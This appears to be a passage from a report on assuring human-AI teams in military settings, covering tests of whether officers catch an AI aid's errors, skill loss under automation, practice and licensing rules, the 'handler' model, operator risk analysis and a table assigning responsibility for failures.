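The requirement would have to specify the task, as in "When the model summarises an operations order, staff officers shall detect at least 80% of the constraints it leaves out." Testers can check this because they can compare the summary with the order. Six tasks would need at least 84 cases that count, even with the shortest test.

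Testers have no set of correct answers against which to check a suggested course of action. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, prefer to call outputs "acceptable" or "unacceptable" because correctness is hard to define for some AI systems. Testers could ask three experienced planners to judge each suggestion and count only those on which all three agree. This would leave out the debatable plans, where officers may most need good judgement.

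Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so testers would have to save a set of outputs and show the same ones to every officer. This would work for a summary but not for a long conversation.

When there are no known correct answers to check the model's output against, a force could use the model only to suggest ideas that officers develop themselves. It could also rely on a justified-confidence claim about something narrower, such as how often the model invents facts. Neither approach would show that officers reject the model's bad plans.

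### A commander who never sees the system

A brigade commander may see only a map of the vehicles that analysts have confirmed. The commander cannot reject a marking, so there is no reliance rate to measure. But the commander decides whether the brigade uses the program and how much risk to accept, and the justified-confidence wording fits those decisions.

Hepworth and colleagues model their proposed form of delegation on mission command, which depends on mutual trust between leaders and subordinates. They accept that a commander can gain confidence in a machine's behaviour, but the machine cannot return it.

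Confidence at this level affects whether the force uses a system at all. *Beyond Human Error*, from the robotics consortium CRUSER at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that commanders will avoid even advanced systems they don't trust if they remain responsible for the results. But a commander may have good reason to refuse. If Annex B contains only desert trials and the brigade is going to a forest, the claim has failed, even if the program would have worked there.

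### Training, practice and licences

If a supplier cannot control crews, the force could put the duty on its own people. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes civilian rules of this kind. To stay active, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Operators also take a yearly operating test. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days.

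Rules like these matter for AI because people can lose a skill when a machine does the work. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Lost skill is one explanation, but the study could not rule out others, such as a change in the mix of patients.

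Gan and Gan also model an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. With their most informative automatic checker, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. But it stops paying for routine practice, so the organisation detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, it detects 86.8% while the checker works and 75% at the first failure. These figures come from a numerical illustration, not measurements, but the reasoning is plausible because a good tool makes practice look like a waste of money.

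The reliance requirement counts only cases that analysts would have judged correctly alone, so they could lose skill and still pass. Suppose their unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 60% after two years with the program. They could reject 80% of the wrong markings that count and meet the requirement, but they would catch only 48% of all the program's errors (0.6 × 0.8), down from 64%. The requirement therefore also needs a minimum unaided accuracy and a date for the next test.

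Retraining after a problem appears may come too late. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, skill declines by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, so the organisation must start with 37% more skill than its minimum. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for civilian teams, proposes regular periods of work without AI to keep skills up. A force could have analysts work one shift a month with the program switched off.

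Practice rules are easy to audit, but they don't guarantee skill, because an analyst could sit through the monthly shift without paying much attention. A licence should therefore also depend on testing each analyst with planted errors. Giving 14 planted errors to each of 40 analysts would require 560 in total, so a force might use a shorter test to identify people who need more training and leave formal proof to the group trial.

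### The handler model

Wood argues that soldiers should be "handlers" of autonomous systems instead of users, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A dog handler cannot see into the dog's mind but learns when it is likely to misbehave. Wood concludes that familiarity matters more than transparency.

Under this model, handlers start working with the system while developers are still training it. The handlers see its data and mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they decide whether conditions are suitable and must halt a strike they judge too dangerous for civilians. Afterwards they help technicians find faults, and they have a say in retraining. They are also responsible for what the system does.

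This is more demanding than a standard training course, and it meets some of the objections to leaving trust to the supplier. A handler who watched the vehicle-finder fail in fog during development is less likely to believe a polished demonstration. But Wood offers the model as a sketch and reports no trial. Wood also acknowledges that familiarity does not directly make behaviour predictable, since pet owners are not always the best at predicting what their animals will do. A handler's licence should therefore test prediction, for instance by showing the handler 50 planned missions and asking in which ones the system would fail.

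The comparison with dogs also fails in a way that affects safety. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistake is usually limited to that dog. A handler with good instincts about one drone might not notice that 200 others share its error.

People can also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. As one remedy, Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software, which can move to a new machine, so that the handler can accept losing the vehicle.

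Cost also limits the handler model. A few specialists could help train a new armed drone, but a force could not send every user of a planning assistant to the firm that trains it. The handler model therefore suits weapons much better than general-purpose software.

### Assuring the people by analysing risk

Engineers can analyze operators' mistakes in much the same way as mechanical faults. Larwood and colleagues at the firm Synoptix map each point where a person and a machine exchange information, list what could go wrong there, and trace the causes and effects.

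Their invented example is an AI system that recommends landing sequences to air-traffic controllers. If a controller repeatedly cannot understand the recommendations in time, the controller may start to ignore the system (disuse) or follow it without understanding (misuse). The cause might be unusual data, or a recommendation that keeps changing when the input changes slightly. Developers can fix an unstable recommendation, while training and clearer displays may improve how the controller responds.

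This analysis can begin before a working system exists, and it shows which reliance tests are worth running. If a wrong marking would only send a drone for a second look, a force could skip the long trial. If it would trigger artillery fire, the force might want a limit stricter than 80%. The rates themselves still have to come from trials.

Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance after the system is fielded. If most analysts accept about 91% of markings and one accepts 200 in a row, that analyst may have stopped checking or may have had a day of easy images. A supervisor should review some of the images to find out which.

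### When the machine passes and the team fails

Suppose the program meets its performance requirement, but analysts accept a wrong marking and artillery hits a farm. Under Wood's model, the handler is responsible. Hepworth and colleagues point out that a chain of human decisions precedes the use of any such system, so people remain responsible even when a machine is involved. But this does not settle which people in the chain should answer for a particular failure.

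A force can settle much of this beforehand. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a US defence toolkit for responsible AI, asks whether supplier and buyer have agreed who is responsible and who is accountable in different scenarios. For the vehicle-finder, a reasonable agreement might look like this:

| What investigators find | Who should answer |
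|---|---|
| The display hid a low-confidence warning | The supplier, and the officials who accepted the display |
| The analysts had missed their refresher training | The training command |
| The trial allowed 20 seconds per marking, but the headquarters allowed 5 | The commander who set the pace |
| A trained analyst had time to check and ignored a clear warning | The analyst |

An agreement like this works only if the contract records the training, pace and conditions that the requirement assumes. Even then, a failed trial may not show whether the display or the training caused the failure. To find out, testers could give similar crews a plain reference display with the same markings. If those crews pass and the crews with the supplier's display fail, the supplier's display is probably the cause. If both groups fail, the force should look at its training.

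Errors can get through even when nobody in the table has done anything wrong. In 1,000 cases like those in the worked example, the aid makes 100 errors, 80 of which the crew could have caught alone. A crew that rejects exactly 80% of those would still accept 16, along with the 20 that neither the crew nor the aid gets right. Both the crew and the supplier have met the requirement. Responsibility for those 36 errors then lies with the official who decided that 80% was good enough, so the assurance case should name that official and give the reasons for the figure.
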